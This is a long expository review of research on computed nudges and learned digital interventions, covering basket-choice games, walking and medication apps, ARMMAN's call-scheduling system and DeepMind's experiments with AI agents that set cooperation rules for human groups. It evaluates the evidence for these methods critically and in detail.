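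In 2023 the same three researchers published a larger set of experiments that included a tougher comparison. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, describe these games and reanalyse a sample of the human results. The player chooses one of several baskets. Each basket holds between 0 and 10 of each type of prize, with an average of 5, and a table shows what each type is worth. The prize values always add up to 30 points, so a basket picked blindly pays 30 × 5 = 150 on average. The numbers of prizes are hidden in cells, and opening a cell costs 2 points. The player's result is

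(value of prize A × number of A prizes) + (value of prize B × number of B prizes) + … − 2 × (cells opened).

In the experiment on computed nudges there were five baskets and five types of prize, which makes 25 cells, and six of the cells were open from the start. The researchers chose those six in three different ways:

| Cells open at the start | Average net points |
|---|---|
| Six at random | 162.68 |
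| Three at random, three with the most extreme values | 169.83 |
| Three at random, three chosen by the computation | 174.48 |

The computation did best, but the rule of showing extreme values achieved about 60% of its improvement over random disclosure. The remaining difference is 4.65 points, worth about a sixth of a cent per game at the exchange rate of 30 points to a cent. The money doesn't matter much in an experiment about how people choose, but a designer who would have to build and check a model of the user might reasonably settle for showing extreme values.

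Familiar nudges had mixed results in the other basket games. In one, players could accept a recommended basket before opening anything. This basket had the most prizes in total, so it would score highest if all prizes were worth the same. The offer raised the share of games in which people chose that basket from 51% to 88%, and their average score from 160.91 to 174.92 points. Their scores rose because the recommended basket was usually a good one. But they apparently could not tell when to turn it down, since they accepted it about as often when another basket was better as when it was the best.

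In another game, a message suggested a randomly selected basket and revealed its largest number of prizes. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, about twice the one-in-six rate expected by chance, but they earned barely more with it (172.09 points) than without it (170.97).

A third game cut the cost of opening the cells for one type of prize from 3 points to 1, and average earnings rose from 169.20 to 178.77. Part of this gain comes from the discount itself, since someone who opened four of the cheaper cells would save 8 points without choosing any better. The points charged for a cell in these games stand in for mental effort, so the discount represents making a fact easier to notice. That would still count as a nudge, whereas a price cut in a real shop would be an economic incentive.

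### Finding out by trial

Callaway and colleagues' program has to predict how people search before it can help them. A designer can do without such a model by trying different settings on many people and comparing their scores. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, did this with a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn the player selects one burning tile on a map. An AI agent trained on the game first gives every burning tile a score between 0 and 1, and the player may select a tile only if

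score(tile) + W ≥ score(best tile) − ε.

W is a small random boost that is never negative. The setting ε determines how much choice the player keeps. At ε = 1 every burning tile is available, and near 0 usually only the agent's top-ranked tile is. The random boost makes players' average score change smoothly with ε, so nearby settings give similar results. The researchers could therefore test a few widely spaced settings, discard the ranges that did clearly worse and look more closely at the rest.

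In all, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. Those who used the system scored about 30% higher than those who played alone, and over 2% higher than the AI agent playing by itself. The agent alone was much better than unaided people, so most of the 30% probably came from its ranking of the tiles. People picking from the agent's shortlist still did slightly better than the agent picking its top-ranked tile, which can happen when a person notices something that the agent's description of the situation leaves out.

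The system takes options away, so it is not a nudge. Straitouri and colleagues also distinguish it from advice, which people can ignore. A player who sees that the agent has misjudged the fire can't overrule it if the right tile is unavailable. That may be acceptable in a game where the agent is usually right, but the system's mistakes are harder to avoid than bad advice.

Other researchers have kept a model of the person but fitted it to data. In *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a glove that tracked 20 joint movements of the hand and converted them into cursor movements. Participants had to work out how their finger movements controlled the cursor while steering it to targets, over 8 blocks of 60 attempts. A nudge was two short vibrations on one fingertip, meant as a suggestion to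 move that finger more. The vibrations were easy to feel but did not push the finger.

A simple policy would respond to the last mistake. The trouble is that a learner can reach the target by means of an awkward habit that will hold them back later, so a good attempt doesn't always mean greater skill. The researchers' model therefore contains a hidden level of skill, h, and two sets of probabilities:

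P(next h | h, target direction, nudge)

P(accuracy and straightness | h, target direction, nudge).

The first describes how a nudge affects learning, and the second describes how skill shows up in the cursor's path. The researchers estimated both from five people who had received vibrations according to a hand-written rule. They then computed a policy that decides before each attempt which finger to nudge, if any, to improve performance over the long run.

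People trained with the computed policy became accurate and efficient significantly faster than people who received either the hand-written rule or no vibrations. This is encouraging, since the model was built from a different group of participants. But that group had only five learners, too few to show reliably how people in general acquire a skill, and the study divided just 30 people among three groups. The researchers also have stroke recovery in mind as a use for this kind of training, and stroke patients might learn quite differently.

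### Outside the laboratory

The basket games lay out every relevant fact in a table, and the players have nothing else to attend to. Outside the laboratory, the effects of nudges have varied widely. Automatic enrolment in American pension plans raised participation by 37 percentage points. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite letters that compared households' electricity use with their neighbours' and reduced consumption by about 2%. In the Dominican Republic, nudges to increase tax compliance brought in an estimated $193 million in 2018, or about 0.22% of the country's economic output.

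One likely reason for the range is that automatic enrolment takes effect when people do nothing, while a letter about electricity works only if someone reads it, cares about it and then turns something off. A small percentage reduction in use can still be worthwhile if the letter is cheap and goes to millions of homes.

We can't infer the average effect of a nudge from these examples, since they measure different outcomes and writers tend to cite nudges that worked. Averaging published trials would not fully solve this, because trials that find no effect are less likely to be published. A fairer estimate would come from organisations that report every trial they run. Designers also devised these nudges without computing them from a model of each person's search, so the nudges' success is evidence for nudging but not for the method of Callaway and colleagues.

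The variation may arise partly because people think about the nudges they meet, as Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Nudges for Thinkers*. A summary of their work, the Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article*, gives the example of a shop that nudges its customers towards healthy food. The nudge may work well if customers agree with the shop about what is healthy and want to eat that way. A customer who thinks the "healthy" cereal is full of sugar has a reason to ignore it, even if the shop displays it prominently.

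Expanding a nudge to a larger population brings in people with different motives. A reminder will do little for people who were going to act anyway, or for those firmly opposed. It may also lead people to replace one useful action with another, so counting only the new action would overstate the benefit. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies baseline motivation and substitution effects.

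### What the program has to be told

The quality of a computed nudge depends on how accurately the designer models the person. In the games, researchers can see from people's clicks which facts they looked at and when they stopped. Callaway and colleagues point out that this search is hidden in everyday decisions, so a designer would have to infer it from behaviour. They expect that even a heavily simplified model might produce helpful nudges, though perhaps not the best ones.

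Cherep and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what happens when the model doesn't fit. They had eight language models, all since superseded, play the basket games. Several searched very differently from people: GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without opening any cells, while GPT-4o Mini opened far too many. The researchers then gave the models the disclosures computed for human players. Four of the eight showed the same pattern as people, earning least with random disclosures, more with extreme ones and most with computed ones, but the other four did not. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a nudge designed for one way of searching may or may not help someone who searches differently.

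Some supporters of nudging hope that large amounts of data will let designers predict which nudges would leave each person better off by their own judgement. *The Nudge Wars*, from *The Review of Austrian Economics*, compares this hope to the socialist calculation debate, a twentieth-century dispute about whether central planners could gather and process enough information to run an economy. The comparison is apt in one respect. Designers need to know what people would have chosen with more time or better information, and data on what people did choose don't directly show this.

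The program also needs to know what each option is worth. In the basket game, the table sets the value of prize D at 17 points for everyone. A pension plan has no such table. Saving more may be plainly sensible for one new employee, while another with expensive debts may do better to pay those off first. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) holds that nobody can assess a nudge's effect on welfare without considering the context. If a designer enters the wrong values, a more accurate model of the person makes matters worse, because the program becomes better at leading people to an option they have good reason to avoid.

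## Do learned interventions improve health and learning in practice?

Someone who installs a walking app has usually already decided to walk more, which gives its designers an advantage over designers of pension nudges. But they still don't know when a prompt will help. A suggestion to take a walk may work at lunchtime and be useless during a meeting, and a person who gets too many suggestions may stop reading them. Several research groups have therefore built programs that send people prompts, measure what people do next, and adjust later prompts accordingly.

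### How a walking app decides whether to send a prompt

HeartSteps is a phone app for people who need more exercise. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm behind its second version, designed for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure is mildly raised. Five times a day, at times the user has chosen, the app either suggests an activity or sends nothing. The choice depends on the person's location, recent walking, and use of the app, as well as the temperature and how many suggestions they have had lately. If the phone's sensors indicate that the person may be driving, the app sends nothing. The algorithm's reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes.

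The program has to estimate β, the difference that a suggestion makes to this reward. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values, with mean μ and variance v. *Thompson sampling* turns this distribution into a decision. The program draws one value of β at random and sends the suggestion if the draw is above a threshold η, so that

P(send) = P(β > η).

The threshold represents the future steps that may be lost if another suggestion wears out the person's patience. When there is little data, the program's draws fall on both sides of the threshold, so it sometimes sends a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. As data accumulates, the distribution narrows and the program mostly does whatever has worked.

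In the real algorithm β is a list of weights, one for each feature of the situation, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a single number. Suppose that μ = 0.10, v = 0.04 and η = 0.05. Then P(send) is about 0.60. Over one day the program sends three suggestions and stays silent twice. After each suggestion the reward is 0.5 lower than the program expected before the draw, which means about 40% fewer steps. After each silence it is 0.5 higher. The nightly update weights each result by A − P(send), where A is 1 for a suggestion and 0 for silence, so the weights are 0.4 and −0.6. If the random variation in the reward has a variance of 1, then

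1/v_new = 1/0.04 + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 26.2

μ_new = [0.10/0.04 + 3 × 0.4 × (−0.5) + 2 × (−0.6) × 0.5] / 26.2 ≈ 0.05.

The estimated benefit of a suggestion has halved, and the probability of sending one the next day, P(send), is about 0.50. One bad day has no larger effect because the starting belief carries as much weight as about 20 such days. Liao and colleagues took their starting beliefs from the first HeartSteps study, in which 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. A strong starting belief keeps the program from adjusting too much after a day when someone left the tracker on a desk, but it also makes the program slower to adjust to a person unlike those 37.

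The researchers also always kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8, so that the program would keep experimenting and statisticians could later compare moments with and without a suggestion.

### What the penalty for pestering counts

The threshold η depends on a running count of recent suggestions, which Liao and colleagues call the dosage:

next dosage = 0.95 × dosage + (1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision).

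With five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. The researchers chose 0.95 after trying various values on data from the first study. With the larger values, a high dosage was clearly associated with a weaker response to the next suggestion.

The program then uses a discount factor γ to estimate how many future steps it would lose by raising the dosage. The researchers built simulated users from the first study's data, ran the algorithm with six values of γ from 0 to 0.95, and kept the value that produced the most simulated reward. They did this three times on different portions of the data and got 0.9 each time. The three runs gave 0.5, 0.75 and 0.1 for another setting, which controls how far the program revises its estimate of the burden as new data come in, so the data did little to determine that setting.

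The value of η strongly affects how often the program sends suggestions. In the worked example, the updated program would send one 60% of the time if η were 0, 50% at 0.05 and 30% at 0.15, with the same estimate of how well suggestions work. The full algorithm earned more total reward than ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores later effects, for 29 of 37 simulated users. The two algorithms also differed in how they estimated the benefit of a suggestion, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty.

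In an early pilot with real users, the penalty worked too slowly. One participant, who had responded strongly at first, began to respond less around 10 July, but the program did not cut back much until 16 July. For another participant, the estimated benefit fell below zero while the chance of a suggestion stayed between 20% and 40%. On average, the eight participants took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, when they had the tracker but no app. The pilot had no comparison group, and the app also included weekly goals, planning and other prompts, so the increase is weak evidence about the algorithm's effect.

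Learning about each person separately is slow, so *IntelligentPooling* (2020) used ten participants to test a version that shares information between users. Because chance partly decides which prompts the program tries on whom, its choices can seem tailored to someone's habits when they are not. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling, which generates many alternative versions of the data, to check whether apparent personalisation in HeartSteps could be due to chance.

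With γ = 0.9 per decision, steps lost a week later count less than 3% as much as steps lost now, so someone getting fed up and deleting the app next month barely affects the program's objective. The penalty also counts annoyance only if it reduces walking, so the program treats a user who resents every message but walks anyway the same as one who enjoys them.

The designers of Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, made the same choice more openly. Its program decides twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, whether to send a message, and a sensor in the toothbrush measures how many seconds they brush. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the program learns from a reward that includes a penalty for sending messages, but that the designers judge it by the reward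 without the penalty. The penalty is therefore a way to increase brushing over time. A designer who valued people's peace for its own sake would have to include it in the final score too.

The first Oralytics trial could not show whether learned timing beats an ordinary reminder, because all participants had the same version of the app. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that the trial had a single arm of 79 participants, each taking part for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) announced a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

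### Half an hour, a day, a pill

Steps taken in the half hour after a suggestion are a poor measure of health, but they make it easier to detect an effect, which should appear quickly, before the rest of the day adds noise. But someone who walks at three o'clock because the phone buzzed may skip the walk they would have taken at five. The program would then record a success even though the person's daily total had not changed.

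A longer window avoids much of this problem. A trial by Google researchers and others, which Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, used

reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the message − usual steps) / usual steps.

Dividing by the person's usual steps makes 500 extra steps worth 0.25 for someone who normally walks 2,000 and less than 0.07 for someone who normally walks 7,500. The program pooled everyone's data, so responses from people who walk little had more influence on what it learned. This weighting seems sensible if the least active people have the most to gain, but it is a judgement about whose steps matter most.

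Taking medication is a closer proxy for health than walking more steps, because a doctor has prescribed the pills for that patient. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the REINFORCE trial, in which the reward was the share of the day's diabetes pills a patient had taken, as recorded by an electronic cap on the bottle. The cap can't detect whether the patient swallowed the pills.

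### Does the learning add anything?

REINFORCE randomly assigned 60 patients to receive either daily text messages chosen by a learning program or no such messages. Over six months, patients took 74.3% of their doses with the messages and 67.7% without. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This is good evidence that text messages can help, though the interval is very wide. It is not evidence that the learning helped, because daily texts chosen at random might have worked as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left out a group with generic messages partly to test the program at its strongest.

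In the DIAMANTE trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. One group got daily texts chosen by Thompson sampling, one got texts chosen at random from the same collection, and one got only a weekly question about their mood. The researchers estimated that daily steps rose by 19% in the first group, 1.6% in the second and 3.9% in the third.

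At first sight this is a clear win for learning. But the groups started from different levels, and the estimates give the following picture:

| Group | Steps per day at the start | Steps per day after 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | 3,197 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 |

By the end, all three groups were walking about the same amount. The group with learned messages had started lower, and some of its rise could be a return to normal after an unusually inactive beginning. On the first day, its members averaged 2,277 steps, against 3,471 and 3,701 in the other groups. The differences in estimated starting levels were not statistically significant, but in a trial of this size, chance differences can easily be large enough to matter.

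The learned group also received more texts. The program sent no motivational message 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the random procedure. Perhaps the program had learned that more messages work better. If so, a designer could get the same benefit without any learning by sending one every day. Among people recruited online, who made up more than 60% of the sample, the three groups' trends did not differ significantly.

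A larger trial from the same line of work found less benefit from learned messages. The StayWell project tested texts based on cognitive and dialectical behaviour therapy with 1,121 adults for 60 days during the pandemic, again comparing learned, random and mood-only versions. Its protocol, *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19*, predicted that learned messages would reduce depression and anxiety more than random ones. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) report that depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24% across the groups, with no statistically significant differences between groups in depression. Without the comparison groups, the 25% drop would have looked like an effect of the learned messages.

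PEARL, by Lee and colleagues, is the largest test so far. It enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States and analysed data from 7,711 of them. Of its four groups, one got no extra messages, one got a daily message with random content and timing, one got messages matched to a questionnaire they had filled in at the start, and one got messages chosen by a learning program. The program used epsilon-greedy, a simpler rule than Thompson sampling. It picks the best-looking message some of the time and a random one otherwise. The table gives the differences between groups in how much daily steps rose from the month before the trial.

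| Comparison | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Learned against no messages | +296 | +210 |
| Learned against random | +218 | +147 |
| Learned against questionnaire | +238 | +135 |
| Random against no messages | +78 | +63 |

In the first month, learned messages did significantly better than random messages, questionnaire-based messages and no messages. Random messages drawn from the same collection did not significantly beat no messages, so this result is the best evidence in any of these trials that choosing messages by learning can add something. The trial's main question, however, concerned the second month, when the advantage over random and questionnaire-based messages was smaller and no longer statistically significant (P = .19 and .20 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The advantage over no messages remained, but that was not one of the four comparisons the researchers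 had designated as primary.

The second month's estimate of 147 steps is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect or with a gain of around 300, so it doesn't prove that learning adds nothing. But even 300 steps is only a few minutes' walk. The group that received only Fitbit's standard reminders raised their daily total by 390 steps in the first month, perhaps because people join such a trial when they are about to become more active anyway. The analysis also left out more than 40% of enrolled participants, mostly because they had withdrawn, had too little data or were ineligible, so the results describe people who kept wearing the device.

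Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward contributed to the decline. The reward covered only the next 24 hours, so it did not discourage messages that worked that day but bored people a month later. PEARL's program also had to send one message every day, so it could not stay silent when a user was tired, as HeartSteps can. It could only change the topic or send the message in the afternoon instead of the morning.

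Another possibility is that the program had little to learn. Its choices depended most on people's earlier walking patterns, weight and age, which hardly change in two months. Compared with the random group, it mainly sent more messages about people's ability to be active and more of them later in the day. A designer could test whether a fixed schedule with that pattern does as well.

### Choosing whom to call

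The value of learning may be clearer when help is scarce. A text costs almost nothing, so a badly chosen one wastes little besides the reader's attention. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, but roughly 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can call some of them each week to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too many to call them all.

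*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that draws up the weekly list of calls. SAHELI treats choosing whom to call as a *restless multi-armed bandit* problem. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, and "restless" means that the options change even when they aren't chosen. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for each engaged woman and 0 for the others, and the team can make at most K calls a week.

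The calls should go to the women for whom a call makes the most difference. Suppose one woman has a 90% chance of listening next week without a call and 92% with one. For a second woman the chances are 30% and 60%, and for a third they are 5% and 6%. A program that called the woman most likely to stop listening would choose the third, but a call raises her chance of listening by only 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the second. SAHELI extends this comparison to later weeks through the *Whittle index*. Suppose the planner received a bonus for not calling a woman. Her index is the smallest bonus that would make not calling her as attractive as calling her, and the women with the highest indices get the calls.

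In a seven-week study of 23,003 women, researchers compared this system with calling women in turn and with making no calls. They measured the cumulative drop in listening from its starting level. Compared with no calls, calling in turn reduced the drop by 5.2%, which was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.74), and the learned list reduced it by 32% (p = 0.044). Comparing the two groups that received calls tests whether the choice of women mattered. That difference had p = 0.098, so the evidence for the learned list is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard.

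A second trial, with 9,000 women, compared two ways of training the system. The original method trains a model to predict each woman's behaviour accurately, then computes the index from those predictions. *Decision-focused learning* instead adjusts the model to increase the listening that its call lists would have produced, as estimated from past records. Decision-focused learning reduced the drop in listening by 31% compared with no calls, while the original method reduced it by only 10%. This suggests that the reward used in training matters as much as the data. The original method had achieved 32% in the first study, so a percentage from any single trial is an unreliable guide to the next.

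Listening to 30 seconds of a message does not necessarily improve a woman's health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the calls changed what women did. From a pool of 34,453 women, it compared those who had answered a call with similar women in a control group whom the system would have chosen. The women who had answered a call scored 28% higher on whether they took calcium after the birth (p = 0.041), about 22% higher on iron (p = 0.098), and 9% higher on a question about the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008).

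These results call for caution, partly because the survey had 23 questions, and about one would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. Women who pick up a health worker's call may also be easier to reach or more interested in their health than women whom nobody tried to call, and matching on the index removes only part of that difference. Because the control group received no calls, the study is evidence on whether calls help the kind of women the system selects, but it can't show whether another way of selecting them would have done as well.

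The reward also leaves out medical risk. A woman with a dangerous pregnancy and a woman with an easy one each count as 1 if they listen. If the woman at higher risk is harder to persuade, the system will tend to call the other. ARMMAN could give more weight to women at higher risk, but its staff would then have to decide how much listening among other women to give up to reach them.

### Practising on simulated learners

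Like the cooking agent, a teaching program can't easily practise on real people, and its first students would suffer from its early mistakes. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, describe an earlier project that used reinforcement learning to pace the activities in an online course and increased what students learned. They note that such studies can require thousands of participants. They trained their own program on simulated people and then tested it on 80 real ones.

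Participants had to subtract one two-digit number from another and judge whether the result was divisible by a given digit. Before each question, the program decided whether to show a progress bar that advanced once a second. The bar creates urgency, which can sharpen attention but can also make people anxious. During training, a second program, built from an existing set of recorded answers, simulated the participant. Real people performed better with the learned schedule than with a random one. As in PEARL, the comparison with a random schedule tests the timing and not merely the bar.

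Time pressure could change how fast the simulated people answered, but the separate model that predicted whether they were right didn't take the pressure into account, so the program couldn't learn in training that hurrying people makes them careless. The test with real participants was therefore essential, but it measured speed and accuracy only during the exercise. A student who answers faster while a bar is moving may not have become better at subtraction. To find out, a teacher would have to remove the bar and test the student again a week later.

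## Can an agent learn rules that lead a group to cooperate?

A text message or a progress bar acts on one person at a time. An agent can also influence people by setting rules for how they deal with each other, such as how they divide a common fund. Economists call the search for good rules *mechanism design*. It is hardest in a social dilemma, where each person gains by not cooperating but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. Researchers at DeepMind have tested three agents that set rules for groups of people. They trained one to win the players' votes and the other two mainly to raise the players' earnings.

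### A rule that wins votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives some coins, puts any number of them into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. If a player receives e coins, contributes c and gets a payout of y, their return for the round is

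e − c + y.

One player, the "head", receives 10 coins a round. The other three all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

The researchers began with three rules that people already argue about:

- The *strict egalitarian* rule splits the fund equally. A contributed coin brings its owner only 1.6/4 = 0.4 coins, so it pays to keep your coins and live off the others. Contributions fell as the rounds went by.
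- The *libertarian* rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in. Contributing everything is then the best choice for everyone, but the head player ends up far ahead.
- The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays according to the fraction of their coins that players contribute, so someone who gives 2 out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. In unequal groups the poorer players learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat.

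Like the program that timed the progress bar, this agent practised on simulated people. These were neural networks that the researchers trained on records from about 4,000 pilot participants. Each network learned to predict a player's next contribution from what everyone had received, contributed and been paid. The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilots, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to their endowments, so the researchers set

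P(vote for A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · D)),

where D is the player's sum of y/e over ten rounds under rule A, minus the same sum under rule B. The agent's reward was the expected number of votes for its rule against the liberal egalitarian one, which had won a simulated tournament among simpler rules. This formula favours poorer players. One extra coin raises D by 0.5 for someone who receives 2 coins a round, but by only 0.1 for the head player.

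New groups then played ten rounds under the agent's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for one of the two. A rule's share of the votes set the probability that the group would play four more paid rounds under it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival rule | Votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
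| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their return | 57% |
| Human referees, trained and paid £2 per vote | 62% |

The agent pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The researchers can describe its rule this simply because the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.

The rule trained without human data failed. In unequal groups it paid mostly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. But when real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too.

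The agent's rule had its narrowest overall win against the liberal egalitarian rule, and the preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, shows that it lost when some players started with much less than others. It got 64.5% of the vote when all players received 10 coins but only 43.5% when the poorer players received 2. The published paper pools the two most unequal conditions, where the agent's rule got 47.4%, and treats the result as a tie.

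### When the highest total loses the vote

Everyone in the game agrees that more coins are better, but they can still disagree about the rule. Take three players who receive 10, 4 and 4 coins. The group's total return is

18 + 0.6 × (coins contributed),

so the rule that draws out the most contributions gives the highest total.

Suppose all three players contribute everything under the libertarian rule. They get back 16, 6.4 and 6.4 coins, 28.8 in total, and no rule can produce more. Now suppose the liberal egalitarian rule applies, and the poorer players still contribute everything but the head player contributes only half of their coins. The fund is then 1.6 × 13 = 20.8 coins. The contributed fractions are 0.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.5, so the head player receives a fifth of the fund and the others two fifths each.

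| | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Head player | 16 | 5 + 4.16 = 9.16 |
| Each of the others | 6.4 | 8.32 |
| Total | 28.8 | 25.8 |

If the players vote for whichever rule pays them more, the liberal egalitarian rule wins two votes to one, although the group loses 3 coins by choosing it. This result depends on the head player continuing to contribute something. A head player who cared only about coins would contribute nothing under this rule and keep 10, and the other two would get 6.4 each, the same as under the libertarian rule. In the experiments, though, most head players began by contributing none, half or all of their coins, so contributing half is realistic.

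A designer could also give weight to equality. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, up to nearly 1, when one person has everything. It is about 0.22 for the libertarian outcome and 0.02 for the other. Multiplying the total by (1 − Gini) gives 22.4 and 25.2, so a designer with this goal would choose the same rule as the voters, though the two choices could differ in other cases. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Economist, an agent that set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise the product of productivity and equality. It taxed every income level at more than 50%, with rates of up to 80% on lower incomes, which real voters would probably reject.

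Majority voting doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose three people must divide 12 coins. A split of (8, 4, 0) loses to (0, 8, 4), which two of them prefer. That loses to (4, 0, 8), which loses to (8, 4, 0). Koster and colleagues found no such cycle in their simulated tournament, but the tournament covered only mixtures of the familiar rules.

After voting, players answered questions about the two rules, and by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule the player thought would make them better off. The agent had therefore learned to satisfy a majority of people with a stake in the outcome, which is different from finding the rule that most people would judge fair.

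### A pool that can run out

The fund in the investment game starts from nothing every round, unlike the stock of fish in a fishery. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four players share a common pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager allocates units from the pool to the players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, the pool can't exceed 200 units, and an empty pool stays empty.

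With equal shares of 50, the players can refill the pool indefinitely if each keeps about 14 and returns 36. A player who keeps all 50 gains 36 immediately and loses only 12.5 from their next share, because the other three bear most of the loss.

The researchers compared the agent with rules of the form

allocation = w · (pool / 4) + (1 − w) · pool · (player's last return / everyone's last returns).

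At w = 1, every player receives the same allocation whatever they do, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. At w = 0, allocations are proportional to what players returned, and 60% of games lasted. But a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and were shut out for good. None of these games ended with all four players still taking part. With a half-and-half mixture, 30% of games lasted, always with all four players.

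As before, the researchers trained simulated players on recorded games, this time 537. They rewarded the agent for the total that players kept over 40 rounds. With 40 new groups of people, 65% of games lasted, and 55% of those still had all four players at the end. The players kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4, although the agent was not rewarded for equality.

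The agent shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable contributors when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then tempted them back with a generous offer. The researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates part of this by letting the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

w = (pool / 200)²².

w is 0.80 when the pool holds 198 units, 0.32 at 190, and below 0.01 at 160. So the manager rewards contributors until the pool is almost full, and only then shares more equally.

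In a final comparison, with 80 groups playing under each, a retrained agent produced a higher total than this formula, but the formula produced more equal outcomes. Players also rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Which one is better therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about the total or the players' ratings. But players may have been rating the explanation as well as the rule, because the researchers explained the formula in some detail and told the agent's players only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

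The researchers also had groups play three games in a row. The total rose from the first game to the third under the agent and fell under the proportional rule, even though the players had written instructions on how to sustain the pool. People responded better to the agent as they gained experience, whereas drivers learned to get around the self-driving car that slowed them down. This supports the idea that influence lasts longer when people benefit from it, though three games in one sitting are a short test. A shared resource may also be spread over many local pools, as with neighbouring wells. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks in which every player is also a pool.

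### Choosing who deals with whom

An agent can also change who interacts with whom, without changing the payoffs. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), 16 players on a network play a game for 15 rounds. A player who cooperates pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains 0.1. A defector pays nothing and still gains 0.1 from each neighbour who cooperates. After each round, a planner recommends links to make or break, and the players involved accept or refuse.

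The simulated players here were simpler than the neural networks in the other two studies. Each player's probability of cooperating depended on its fixed disposition to cooperate, how many neighbours it had, and how many of them were cooperating. The researchers fitted these probabilities, and the chance of accepting a recommendation, to data from earlier groups of people. They trained the planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds on a reward that combined players' earnings with the quality of its recommendations.

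Groups started with about 70% of players cooperating. By the last round the figures were:

| Planner | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|
| No changes to links | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Separate cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 77.7% |

The learned planner nearly always recommended making links between cooperators and breaking links between defectors. Early on, it also linked many defectors to cooperators, but later it broke more of these links. A typical defector ended up with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. A hand-written version of this strategy worked about as well with 14 further groups.

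The researchers fitted the simulated players to the comparison groups, so those groups played before the planner was trained. A change in who signed up could therefore explain part of the gap. But in two later tests, cooperation fell under planners that gave players many links regardless of their choices, which makes that explanation less likely.

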